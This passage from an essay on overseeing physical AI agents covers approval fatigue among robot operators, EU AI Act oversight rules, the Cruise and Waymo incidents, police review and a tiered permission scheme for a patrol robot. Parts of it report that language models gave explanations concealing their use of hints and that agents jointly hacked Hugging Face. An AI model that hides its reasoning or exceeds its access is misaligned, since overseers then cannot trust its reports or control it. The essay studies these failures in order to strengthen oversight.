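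If the same thing happens to robot operators, it could happen quickly, because the operator with ten robots receives 50 requests in two and a half hours. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. An employer could also limit the number of requests one person handles before a longer break.

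Other research suggests that the content of the requests also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A few involved both. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products are like this, showing a raw command on a single line. The equivalent for a robot would be a box that reads "Approve contact?" An operator needs to see the previous minute of video, what the robot proposes to do and which facts it is relying on.

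Claude Code's users take more care with plans than with individual permission requests. They reject 39% of plans and 3% of requests. Some must reject a plan only because they want the work done another way, but people evidently do read the plans. A robot could likewise ask its operator to approve a whole plan, such as following a person at five metres for up to three minutes. The operator would face fewer decisions, although the approval would have to lapse if the person did something unexpected.

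Rules written in advance help only if they specify whether an action is allowed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules for an AI agent, but 114 of the 140 rules told the agent to ask. The agents then carried out 148 excessive actions, 133 of which users had personally approved. For private data, a rule of "never" would have blocked every excessive action and no necessary one. If a warehouse company would refuse every request to grab a trespasser, it should forbid the robot to grab people instead of leaving the decision to a tired operator.

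*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents and found that they often force users to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer that decides for them with little transparency or control. Automated reviewers also make mistakes. In a test reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the Claude Code reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. A robot's owner could let an automated check refuse requests but never approve the serious ones, so that the operator sees fewer requests and has more time for each.

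The operator may still give too much weight to the machine's suggestions, a tendency known as automation bias. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants a computer aid that was usually right. These participants missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. If a robot labels someone an "intruder" before requesting approval, the operator may make the same mistake.

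### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires the designers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible while the systems are in use, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page explains. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The Act covers companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, including American and British ones.

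The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces). Under *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent and trained people have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A shop's guards may therefore need two people to confirm a match when the police do not, even though a police mistake can put someone in a cell.

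A second approver's value depends on how carefully each approver checks. If two approvers each caught 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and erred independently, together they would catch about 25%. At the 5% catch rate of a long session, they would catch about 10%. Two people who each caught 80% would catch 96%. Real pairs may do worse, because each may assume the other has checked, and both may be looking at the same blurred photograph. Two-person confirmation also doubles the work, which lengthens the queue unless the company hires more staff.

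None of these duties applies yet. Most of the Act's provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the timetable. The current dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These include remote biometric identification.
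- **2 August 2028** for AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

The same regulation moved machinery to a part of the EU's AI Act where the technical duties do not apply directly, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* and the French organisation EUROGIP explain. Rules about how people oversee a patrol robot's movements will therefore come mainly from machinery law. Face-recognition software on the same robot would probably still fall under Article 14.

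Regulators also lack an agreed way to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. Anthropic's experiment shows that companies could plant test requests, much as a court could plant test warrant applications. Regulators could require companies to report the results.

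### Stopping is also an action

Under the Act, a person should be able to halt a system "in a safe state", which assumes that one exists. A fallback state is what a machine does when it may not proceed and no human has answered. Software usually has a safe fallback. When the automated check blocks Claude Code three times in a row, the program prompts its user, or shuts down if it is running without one. The unfinished work does no harm. A heavy, fast machine may hurt someone by stopping, or by moving to its designated stopping place.

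The clearest example comes from Cruise, a driverless-car company that General Motors owned. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her at 18.6 mph and stopped, according to Smart Cities Dive. Its software then wrongly classified the accident as a side-impact collision and, as programmed, began to pull over (Fortune, 2024). The woman was pinned underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured but survived.

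Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that engineers at the consultancy Exponent traced this to three errors. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Pulling over was a new movement that needed its own check that nobody was in the way, but the designers had treated it as the safe choice. It is sensible after a minor bump, because a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash.

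A remote operator could hardly have prevented the dragging, because a car moving at 7.7 mph covers 20 feet in less than two seconds. A better rule would have kept the car still after contact with a person until a human confirmed that nobody was underneath. The Santa Monica car came closer to following this rule. It stopped in its lane almost immediately after hitting the child, and a remote agent later directed it to the kerb. But Waymo's letter to Markey describes a system designed to pull over after a collision with or without human confirmation. Pulling over without confirmation is safe only if the car can reliably detect a person beneath it.

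Staying still is not always safe either, as the delayed ambulance in San Francisco shows. Other machines have their own difficulties:

- A drone can hover only until its battery runs low, and then it must land or leave.
- A humanoid robot that cuts its power may fall on someone.
- A robotic arm that freezes while holding a wrist continues to hold it.

Exponent (2026) advises developers of physical AI to decide who or what provides the fallback, and to set limits on speed and force that apply regardless of the AI model's output. A robot that works alone at night must provide the fallback itself, because the fallback is needed when nobody answers its request. Low limits also reduce the harm from a wrong choice, since a robot that can only move slowly and stops at the slightest contact may bump a person but is unlikely to drag them.

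In the warehouse yard, the robot should ask for approval to block the gate before it enters the gateway. Its request might go unanswered for ten minutes. It should treat the silence as a refusal, keep its distance, continue recording and pass the request to another operator, all of which is easy if it is still beside the fence. If it has already entered the gateway to save time, it is confining the stranger while it waits, and it can only release them by driving off with somebody close to its wheels.

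## Review after the event

If the patrol robot in the warehouse yard blocks the gate, somebody should find out afterwards why it did and whether the owner's rules allowed it. Police departments have long asked such questions when officers use force, and researchers have measured the effects of some of these reviews.

### From the officer's report to the review board

Los Angeles police officers answered a call about an assault with a deadly weapon, and a 23-year-old man pointed a rifle at them. Police fired guns and a beanbag shotgun. According to a public summary from the LAPD (2021), the man was mentally ill and the gunfire did not hit him.

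In Los Angeles, a police shooting goes through several stages of review even when every bullet misses. The officers must first tell a supervisor that they have fired. Since January 2021, California law has required every police agency to have a use-of-force policy that includes reporting procedures, according to guidelines from California POST (2020), the state's police training commission. When an officer only wrestles someone to the ground, a sergeant comes to the scene, interviews that person and any witnesses, photographs injuries and sends a report up the chain of command. After a shooting, specialist detectives take over the investigation and interview the officers separately.

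The detectives also collect video, because an early account can be badly wrong. When an officer killed George Floyd in 2020, the Minneapolis police first announced that a man had died after a "medical incident". A bystander's video showed the officer kneeling on Floyd's neck. Departments disagree about whether officers may watch video of an incident before giving a statement. Watching it can correct honest mistakes of memory, but it lets officers tailor their account to the footage.

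The file then goes to a Use of Force Review Board, made up mostly of senior officers, which advises the chief of police. The chief makes a recommendation to the Board of Police Commissioners, five civilians who decide whether the officers followed policy. In a different case, decided in August 2017, the commissioners considered the views of the review board, the chief and an inspector general, along with the officers' training records and the suspect's criminal history, according to the LAPD (2021). Showing them the criminal history is questionable, because it cannot have made the officers' force more reasonable if they did not know about it at the time.

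The commissioners can find that a shooting broke policy, but they do not punish anyone. The chief decides whether to seek discipline, county prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and the person shot at may sue. These processes apply different standards, so an officer cleared in one may still be found at fault in another.

### Outside referral and the purposes of review

In Los Angeles, the police usually investigate first and others check their work. England and Wales have a stricter rule for the most serious cases. If someone dies or is seriously injured following contact with police officers, their force must refer the case to the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) by the end of the next day. The force must also refer some alleged misconduct, such as serious assault and serious corruption. The IOPC then decides whether to investigate with its own staff, direct the force's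 investigators or leave the case to the force.

Independent investigators need to take over quickly because whoever controls the scene controls much of the evidence. After police shot Jean Charles de Menezes in 2005, the head of the Metropolitan Police tried to keep the IOPC's predecessor away, and its investigators took over only several days later. By then the police had wrongly told the public that de Menezes's clothing and behaviour had added to their suspicions.

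That one shooting led to years of proceedings, which served four purposes:

| Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|
| Blame | Prosecutors charged no individual officer, but a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police, and the judge fined it £175,000 |
| Compensation | The family settled its claim in 2009 |
| Learning | A coroner recommended changes to how police run such operations |
| Public account | The outside investigators published two reports, and officers gave evidence at a public inquest |

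Pursuing one of these purposes can hinder another. An officer who expects a prosecution has good reason to say nothing, but the department needs to know what happened. A US police department can order an officer to answer questions or lose the job, but under *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), prosecutors cannot use those answers against the officer. Similarly, nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a US lawsuit for damages. This makes it easier for companies and crews to be frank, but it can make it harder for the people they have injured to prove their claims.

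Police officers rarely pay compensation themselves. Joanna Schwartz examined civil rights payments by 81 US police agencies for a 2014 study and found that governments had paid 99.98% of the money. Someone harmed by a police robot would therefore seek compensation from much the same payer as someone harmed by an officer, but blame is harder to transfer to a machine.

### Does review change what officers do?

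Some police departments require officers to file a report whenever they point a gun at someone, even if they do not fire. Of the policies Jennings and Rubado (2017) examined in *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force*, only this one was associated with significantly lower rates of fatal police shootings. As they explain on the political science site Good Authority, they used 5,141 shootings from 2000 to 2015 to calculate death rates for more than 1,100 departments, about 46% of which had the rule. They estimated that at least 40 fewer people would have died if the ten departments with the highest death rates had required these reports. They found no sign that the rule put officers in more danger.

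As Jennings and Rubado acknowledge, this is only a correlation. Their interviews suggested that the departments most committed to good practice may be the ones that adopt the rule, so its apparent effect could come from everything else those departments do. The timing is also uncertain because the policy data come from a 2013 survey, and a department counted as having the rule may have introduced it after most of the deaths.

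*Use of force policies associated with less police violence*, a summary by Wesley Jennings published by the group Campaign Zero, describes a "gradual, permanent reduction" in police shootings in Dallas after the city introduced a gun-pointing report. Following one department through a change gives better evidence than comparing cities, but anything else that changed in Dallas at the same time could have contributed.

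The evidence on body cameras is much stronger, and mostly disappointing. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, randomly assigned 1,189 officers in Washington, DC, to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without, and followed them for at least seven months. Their best estimate was that cameras led to 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87. The data fit anything from about 100 fewer to about 245 more, including no effect. Public complaints did not change significantly either.

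The officers assigned cameras did use them, uploading about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others. But about a third of calls brought both officers with cameras and officers without, which could have hidden an effect. To check for this, Yokum and colleagues looked for a change across the whole department after the cameras arrived, and found none. They also relied on officers' own reports of force. In 2020, Cynthia Lum and colleagues reviewed 30 studies from various places and found fewer complaints but no consistent effect on force. One plausible reason is that officers have little to fear from a recording that nobody is likely to watch.

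Early-warning systems use complaints and force reports to identify officers who may need help or closer supervision. In a 2001 study, Samuel Walker and colleagues reported that complaints against such officers in Minneapolis fell by 67% in the year after the department intervened. The study had no comparison group, though, and officers selected in their worst year will usually improve in the next one anyway. In Chicago, Greg Stoddard, Dylan Fitzpatrick and Jens Ludwig (2024) found that past records partly predict misconduct, and that a simple count of complaints is a useful guide. These findings make it easier to decide which officers to help, but do not show that the help works.

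Court-supervised reform combines all these measures. In a consent decree, a city agrees with the US Justice Department to change its policing, and a judge can enforce the agreement. Li Sian Goh (2020) compared departments over time and found about 29% fewer police killings where a decree came with a court-appointed monitor, but no clear reduction from weaker kinds of federal intervention. The decrees were not assigned at random, so other differences between cities may explain some of this. But Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer (2020) studied five cities where a federal investigation followed a notorious police killing and estimated almost 900 additional homicides over two years, probably because officers sharply reduced contact with the public. Investigations that did not follow such an incident seemed to reduce crime slightly.

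The evidence on review boards is thinner, and Fyfe's New York study could not isolate the board's effect. William Terrill and Jason Ingram (2016) compared complaints in eight US cities and found that departments upheld more of them where civilians reviewed the decisions. Civilian review evidently affects the outcome of complaints, but those data cannot show whether it also affects what officers do on the street.

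### What a machine's log can and cannot show

The prospect of a review will probably not deter a robot, so the review has to work by changing the robot's software, its limits or the conduct of the companies responsible for it. These changes depend on a reliable record of what happened.

A well-designed robot's log can be a far better record of an encounter than an officer's memory. It can include the video, the detector's output and score, the action the software proposed, the operator's response and how hard the motors pushed. Engineers can also rerun the encounter on the same software version and change one fact at a time, which is impossible with an officer. They can test, for example, whether the robot would have blocked the gate for a person in a hood but not for one in a delivery uniform. AI models can respond differently to identical inputs, so a single rerun proves little, but a few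 hundred would show how often the robot blocks the gate.

Asking the model to explain itself is less reliable. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions and gave plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. Anthropic researchers (2025) slipped hints into questions and checked whether models' explanations disclosed their use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may disclose more, but a reviewer should still treat a model's explanation as a lead to check against the log. A model that reads its own log before explaining an action is much like an officer who watches the video before writing a report.

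The company that owns the log may also have an interest in how people read it. In 2016 a Knightscope robot collided with a 16-month-old boy in a California shopping centre. His parents said it knocked him down and ran over his foot. The company said that the robot had swerved to avoid him, that he had run backwards into it, and that its sensors had registered no vibration. The public could not check that account against the data.

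Evidence from sources other than the robot helps a review. The school bus that a Waymo car passed in Austin in January 2026 had its own cameras, which photograph vehicles that fail to stop, according to the NTSB. In a warehouse yard, a fixed camera that the robot's maker does not control could provide similar evidence. Somebody outside the company should also be able to obtain the complete log after an injury. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a recent example from software, in which an outside group examined how OpenAI's agents had together hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

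### Who has to report, and what

Driverless cars have the most developed reporting rules of any physical AI agent. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has a standing order that requires named companies to report crashes on public roads. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the current version. Companies must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leaves a driverless car or another vehicle needing a tow, or involves hitting a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. They report many lesser crashes that cause property damage in monthly reports.

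Two details of the order would suit other robots. It applies if the software was driving at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so handing over control at the last moment does not exempt the company. The duty to report begins when the company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story, even if it has not verified the facts. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report on January 28, according to NHTSA (2026).

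The order does not cover near-misses. Some commenters wanted broader reporting, but NHTSA replied that including incidents without any impact would increase the burden on companies. It estimates that companies already spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order. Gun-pointing reports, by contrast, exist to record encounters in which nobody fired.

A reporting rule limited to crashes can miss unsafe driving that doesn't cause one. In the autumn of 2025, for example, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. None of the cars hit anyone, so the order did not require a report. Waymo's monitoring detected a case on September 22, which the company later identified as the first of a series. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

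Near-miss reports should take less work for a robot than for an officer, because software can assemble most of the report from the log. A warehouse company could have one for every time its robot stood in somebody's way. It would still have to pay someone to read them, or they could go unread, like body-camera footage that nobody watches. At present, companies largely decide for themselves whether to produce and review such reports. NHTSA's order covers only vehicles on public roads, so it does not apply when a patrol robot knocks over a stranger in a private yard.

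### One fault and one fix for a whole fleet

According to Waymo's filing on the buses, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long had a feature that stops them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how they predicted what other road users would do. With the new software, a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on. The feature and the software change may each have seemed sensible on their own, but together they produced a dangerous error in up to 3,067 cars.

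The correction was almost as quick. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, a safety committee approved an urgent fix on October 30, and every car had it by November 17. The company then filed a recall. For driverless cars, this is usually a formal notice of a defect and a software update, with no garage visit.

However, the fix may not have solved the problem. NHTSA says most of the incidents it has identified happened after November 17, and in November 2026 it opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Austin's school district alone documented 19 violations.

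Those figures do not necessarily mean the update failed. In the January case in Austin, a remote agent gave a wrong answer, so the update could have removed one cause and left others. The incident count also depends on how many cars are on the road and how closely people are watching them. The regulator could learn more by comparing violations per thousand encounters with stopped buses before and after the update.

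In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving and made changes, but on May 18 seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume freeway trips on June 25, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Seven cars running the same program can easily make the same mistake on the same day, which would be unlikely with seven human drivers.

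The second fix also failed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9. A day after the last three incidents, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country and recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, although nobody had been hurt in the closed lanes.

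That recall had no permanent remedy when Waymo filed it, so for now the cars stay off freeways. This reduces their authority, much like taking an officer off patrol during an inquiry. It works even while the engineers are still looking for the cause, and the company can test the next fix without asking the public to trust it. After an injury, a patrol robot's owner could similarly withdraw the robot's permission to approach people while still letting it film.

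Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company had already updated the fleet by November 6.

Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That is a good reason to keep them on the road, but it doesn't explain why a particular car entered a construction site. Police chiefs likewise have to explain each shooting, even if their officers rarely shoot anyone.

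### Who answers for the machine

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, a California law has let officers send a notice of the violation to the company instead. Unlike the car, the company can lose money and permits, and its managers can lose their jobs.

Companies can also mislead regulators after an accident. When a Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, the company's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine and a separate $1.5 million penalty to the regulator. The motive to hide what happened lay with the people reporting the crash, not the software driving the car. Rules on honesty in a review therefore have to bind people and companies.

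Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is due to take full effect in 2027, is built on this idea. An authorised company must answer for how each self-driving vehicle drives, and a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drove itself. It will be a crime for the company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them, and the Act says their job is not to assign blame.

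No comparable scheme makes one company responsible for a patrol robot. Its maker, its owner and the firm that employs the remote operator may all have contributed to an injury. In most US states and in England and Wales, the maker can be liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness, while the others are usually liable only if they or their staff were careless. An employer is normally liable when a guard injures someone while working, but a robot is not an employee, so that rule covers the operator's mistakes but may not cover the robot's.

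It would be sensible to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the harm. Suppose the robot in the yard traps an early delivery driver against the gate. The maker should be responsible if a software update had made the robot's detector worse. The warehouse company should be responsible if it had lowered the score the robot needs before it blocks anyone, or had never entered the delivery times. If an operator approved the action after two seconds without looking at the video, the operator's employer should be responsible, and perhaps also whoever gave that operator 20 robots to supervise.

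The driver with a crushed foot cannot be expected to know which of these happened, because the companies own the log that holds the evidence. One solution is to require the owner to pay the driver first and let it recover the money from whoever was at fault. The owner chose to put the robot in the yard, can insure against the risk, and can insist on access to the log when it signs the contract.

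## A tiered scheme for a physical agent, worked through

Before a robot starts work, an owner who will have to pay for its mistakes should decide what it may do. Researchers and companies have published several schemes that could help, most of them designed for software agents. The schemes grade different things, so a robot that parks in a gateway can look harmless under one and risky under another.

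### What the published schemes grade

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. From the lowest level to the highest, the user is an operator who directs the work, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver, and an observer who can only watch and press an emergency stop. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, though the essay notes that an agent may find it hard to tell which actions are consequential. The essay also proposes measuring an agent's level by adding human help step by step until the agent succeeds at a task, but nobody had run that test when the essay was published.

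Zheng and colleagues rate an agent's capability and its authority on separate five-level scales. ExxonMobil has applied the scales to two software systems and keeps each system's authority one level below its capability. The first system repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised, but a person has to approve consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt other data. The second reads oilfield reports and may only give advice, partly because physical mistakes, such as putting the wrong equipment down a well, are largely irreversible. The company uses both systems but has not yet evaluated whether the levels lead to better decisions.

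*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) proposes a scheme that grades a robot's physical actions mainly by irreversibility, on a scale from 0 to 1. Actions below 0.3 count as reversible, like moving a cup, and those from 0.3 to 0.7 as partly reversible, like rearranging furniture. Actions at 0.7 or above count as irreversible, like making a surgical cut or touching a vulnerable person, and the robot must get fresh consent from a human before taking them, whatever their other scores are. Consent covers only certain places and expires after a set time. Haklidir has not built a prototype.

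Other schemes let permission change as the agent works. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, uses the phrase "graduated authority" for giving trusted agents more freedom. An agent would have standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes work it would need permission for each task, with human approval where appropriate, and software would cancel its permissions if its reputation suddenly fell. The paper points out that an agent could earn a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. A patrol robot might do this unintentionally, because a thousand nights without incident would show that it can patrol but not that it can judge when to block a gate.

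*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties an agent's authority to the evidence that supports it. In one of 48 software tests, a trading agent could place orders of up to $10,000 because it had passed an evaluation in normal markets. When the simulated market became abnormal, that evaluation was still genuine but no longer applied, so the software cut the limit to $1,000 and let the agent only propose orders. In another test, the software rejected an order that it had approved before such a change. Changing the dashboard's colour theme correctly had no effect.

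A simulation in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a scheme can fail. Its rule combines trust, stability and risk into one score, raises authority slowly and cuts it at once if the score drops sharply. Across 100 simulated runs with a sudden decline, the agent had too much authority for an average of 0.8 of the 20 intervals in which conditions were bad. When the same decline was gradual, the figure was between 15.9 and 18.9. The rule compared each score only with the previous one, so a gradual decline rarely triggered a cut. Comparing each score with a fixed minimum for the current level would fix this, though authority might then switch back and forth when the score is close to the minimum.

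| Scheme | What it grades | Testing so far | A robot that parks in the only gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's role | None | Depends on whether the designer counts parking as consequential |
| Zheng and colleagues | Permission, apart from capability | In use for two software systems, not evaluated | Needs supervision if the risk review notices the confinement |
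| Haklidir | Irreversibility | None | Probably the lowest band, since the robot can drive away |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Stakes and reputation | None | Standing permission, unless somebody classes it as high-stakes |
| Shajari | Current evidence | 48 software tests | Whatever the owner's policy allows, and less in untested conditions |
| Shihab and colleagues | A score for trust, stability and risk | 100 simulated runs | No answer, since the levels have no actions attached |

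None of the tests involved a physical robot among people. The last column also shows that a scheme with sensible levels can still miss a detention if nobody has recognised parking as one.

### How sure the robot has to be

A scheme for the warehouse yard needs thresholds for evidence, and a short calculation can supply them. Let W be the cost of acting wrongly, M the cost of wrongly holding back, and p the probability that the action is warranted. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, because it does harm only when it was unwarranted. Holding back has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore better only if:

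(1 − p) × W < p × M, which means p > W / (W + M)

The costs below are illustrative and have no particular unit, because only the ratio between them matters.

| Action | W | M | Act only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a spoken warning | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Call the operator | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Follow the person at a distance | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Block the gate | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Hold the person | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |

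An alert from the hypothetical detector, whose alerts are right 17% of the time, therefore justifies only a warning and a call to a human. The threshold for holding someone comes from treating a wrongful detention as ten times as bad as an escape. William Blackstone's eighteenth-century maxim that ten guilty people should go free rather than one innocent suffer uses the same ratio.

Calling a human is useful mainly because it can change p. Doctors face a similar choice when they can order a test before treating someone. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test first in between, where the test is worth its cost and risk.

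The same method works for the gate. Suppose the operator approves blocking it for 90% of real intruders and mistakenly for 10% of other people, and that each request adds a loss of 1. If the probability p that the person is an intruder is 17%, the expected loss is 8.5 for leaving the gate clear, 41.5 for blocking it, and 6 for asking first. Asking is best when p is between 12% and 88%. If the operator approves, p rises from 17% to about 65%, which is enough to justify blocking the gate but not holding anyone.

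This result depends on a careful operator. In Anthropic's coding study, the testers refused only about 14% of dangerous commands. An equally lax operator would wrongly approve 86% of the requests about innocent people, and approval would raise p only from 17% to 18%. The loss from asking would then be about 37.5, more than four times the loss from leaving the gate clear. An owner should measure how often the operators refuse planted bad requests before treating their approval as evidence.

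Another weakness of the formula is that an owner who chooses both numbers will be tempted to make M large, because a theft mostly harms the owner while confinement harms the visitor. A reviewer can check for this by looking at the ratio between the two numbers. For a 17% alert to justify blocking the gate, missing an intruder would have to be almost five times as bad as confining an innocent person, and the owner should have to defend that ratio in writing.

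The meaning of "warranted" also changes from row to row. A warning is warranted if the person has no business in the yard, but blocking the gate is warranted only if it would also stop a crime that matters, so the 17% is too generous for the more serious actions. A favourable calculation does not make an action lawful, and the owner still needs a legal privilege before the robot may detain anybody.

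### The tiers for the yard

The tiers in the scheme below are based on what happens to the person. The times and distances are examples that an owner would have to adjust after trials on the site.

| Tier | Permitted acts | Evidence needed | Who approves | When permission lapses | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | Film from at least five metres away | None | The owner, in advance | The person leaves | Video, for 30 days unless there is an incident |
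| 2. Address | Ask for a name, ask the person to leave, call the operator | 5% to speak, 9% to call | The owner, in advance | The person explains or leaves, or after three messages | The words, the language and any reply |
| 3. Follow | Follow at five metres, sound an alarm | 25%, and a specific fact besides being there | The operator | After three minutes, or if the person leaves, sits down or falls | The operator's reason, the route and the closest distance |
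| 4. Obstruct | Stand in the person's way out | Over 50%, and facts that give a legal power to detain | An operator who has watched the video and spoken to the person, and a supervisor | After five minutes, if the operator stops watching, or if there is danger inside | Everything since the encounter began, for review the next day |
| 5. Touch or hold | None | No evidence is enough | Nobody | Does not apply | Any contact, as an accident |

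The fifth tier is empty because the yard contains only goods, the owner has little legal basis for letting a machine hold people, and an alert is very unlikely to reach 91%. An ordinary warehouse should probably leave the fourth tier switched off too, though a site that stores explosives might have a reason to use it.

Permissions should also shrink when the evidence behind them stops applying, as in Shajari's trading tests. If the owner tested the detector on dry nights and it starts to snow, the robot should go back to watching and speaking until somebody has checked how well the detector works in snow. Each approval should record the facts it rests on, so the software can cancel the approval when those facts change.

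In the opening case, the alert is right 17% of the time, so the robot films the silent stranger, plays its two requests and calls the operator. It should not treat the silence as further evidence of a crime, because a thief who hears a voice will often leave, while someone who is deaf, ill or confused may well stay.

The operator can learn much more than the robot. The operator can ask the person live whether they are hurt, turn on a light, show the question as text on a screen and check the list of deliveries. If a driver is booked for six o'clock, the operator ends the encounter by directing the person to a waiting area. If the video shows bolt cutters and a damaged lock, the operator can let the robot follow the person and call the police. If the video shows nothing new, a guard or a police officer should come and look.

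If no operator answers, the robot stays in its fallback state beside the fence, and its call goes to the guard company. A thief might get away, but the owner could reduce that risk by having the robot report an open gate at midnight, before anyone enters.

### A robot that only stands in the doorway

A list of permitted movements wouldn't work for the doorway, because the effect of a movement depends on where the robot makes it. "Drive two metres and stop" is harmless in the middle of a yard but confines someone if the robot stops in the only exit. Similarly, a robot that opens a gate may let a small child out onto a road, although Haklidir gives opening a door as an example of a fully reversible action.

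Robot simulations show the same problem with objects. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, studied a simulated arm that learned to push things around a table with nobody to reset the scene. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. When they added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table as often as before, but the arm could always get them back.

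*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses default scores for this, which a user can override. Reading a file scores 0 for irreversibility, sending an outside message scores 0.80, and permanently deleting something scores 1.00, but backups or approval steps can change these scores. A robot's owner could likewise start with default scores for movements and override them wherever the site makes a movement more serious.

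The robot can check directly whether it would confine someone. Its navigation software already plans routes for the robot, so it can also plan a route out for each person it sees. If stopping somewhere would remove the last route, or leave a gap too narrow for a wheelchair, the software should classify the stop as obstruction. The check has to include every robot on the site, since two of them can close a gap that neither could close alone. The owner should also mark the gateway as a place where a robot may never stop just because it is convenient, since it might break down there.

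Irreversibility is a poor guide to how bad a confinement is. Ten minutes in a locked yard leave no physical trace, and driving away seems to undo them, while a small scratch on a trailer is permanent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which grades automated actions in software, calls reversibility the most important criterion but scores the severity of harm separately. Robots need both scores, and they should not be averaged, because an average can hide one very bad score. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), physical agents score 3 for autonomy, authority to act, possible spread of damage and reversibility, yet average only 1.92 across all its dimensions. The framework still places them in its high-risk tier, but it grades whole agents, so it cannot rate a robot's speech separately from its grip.

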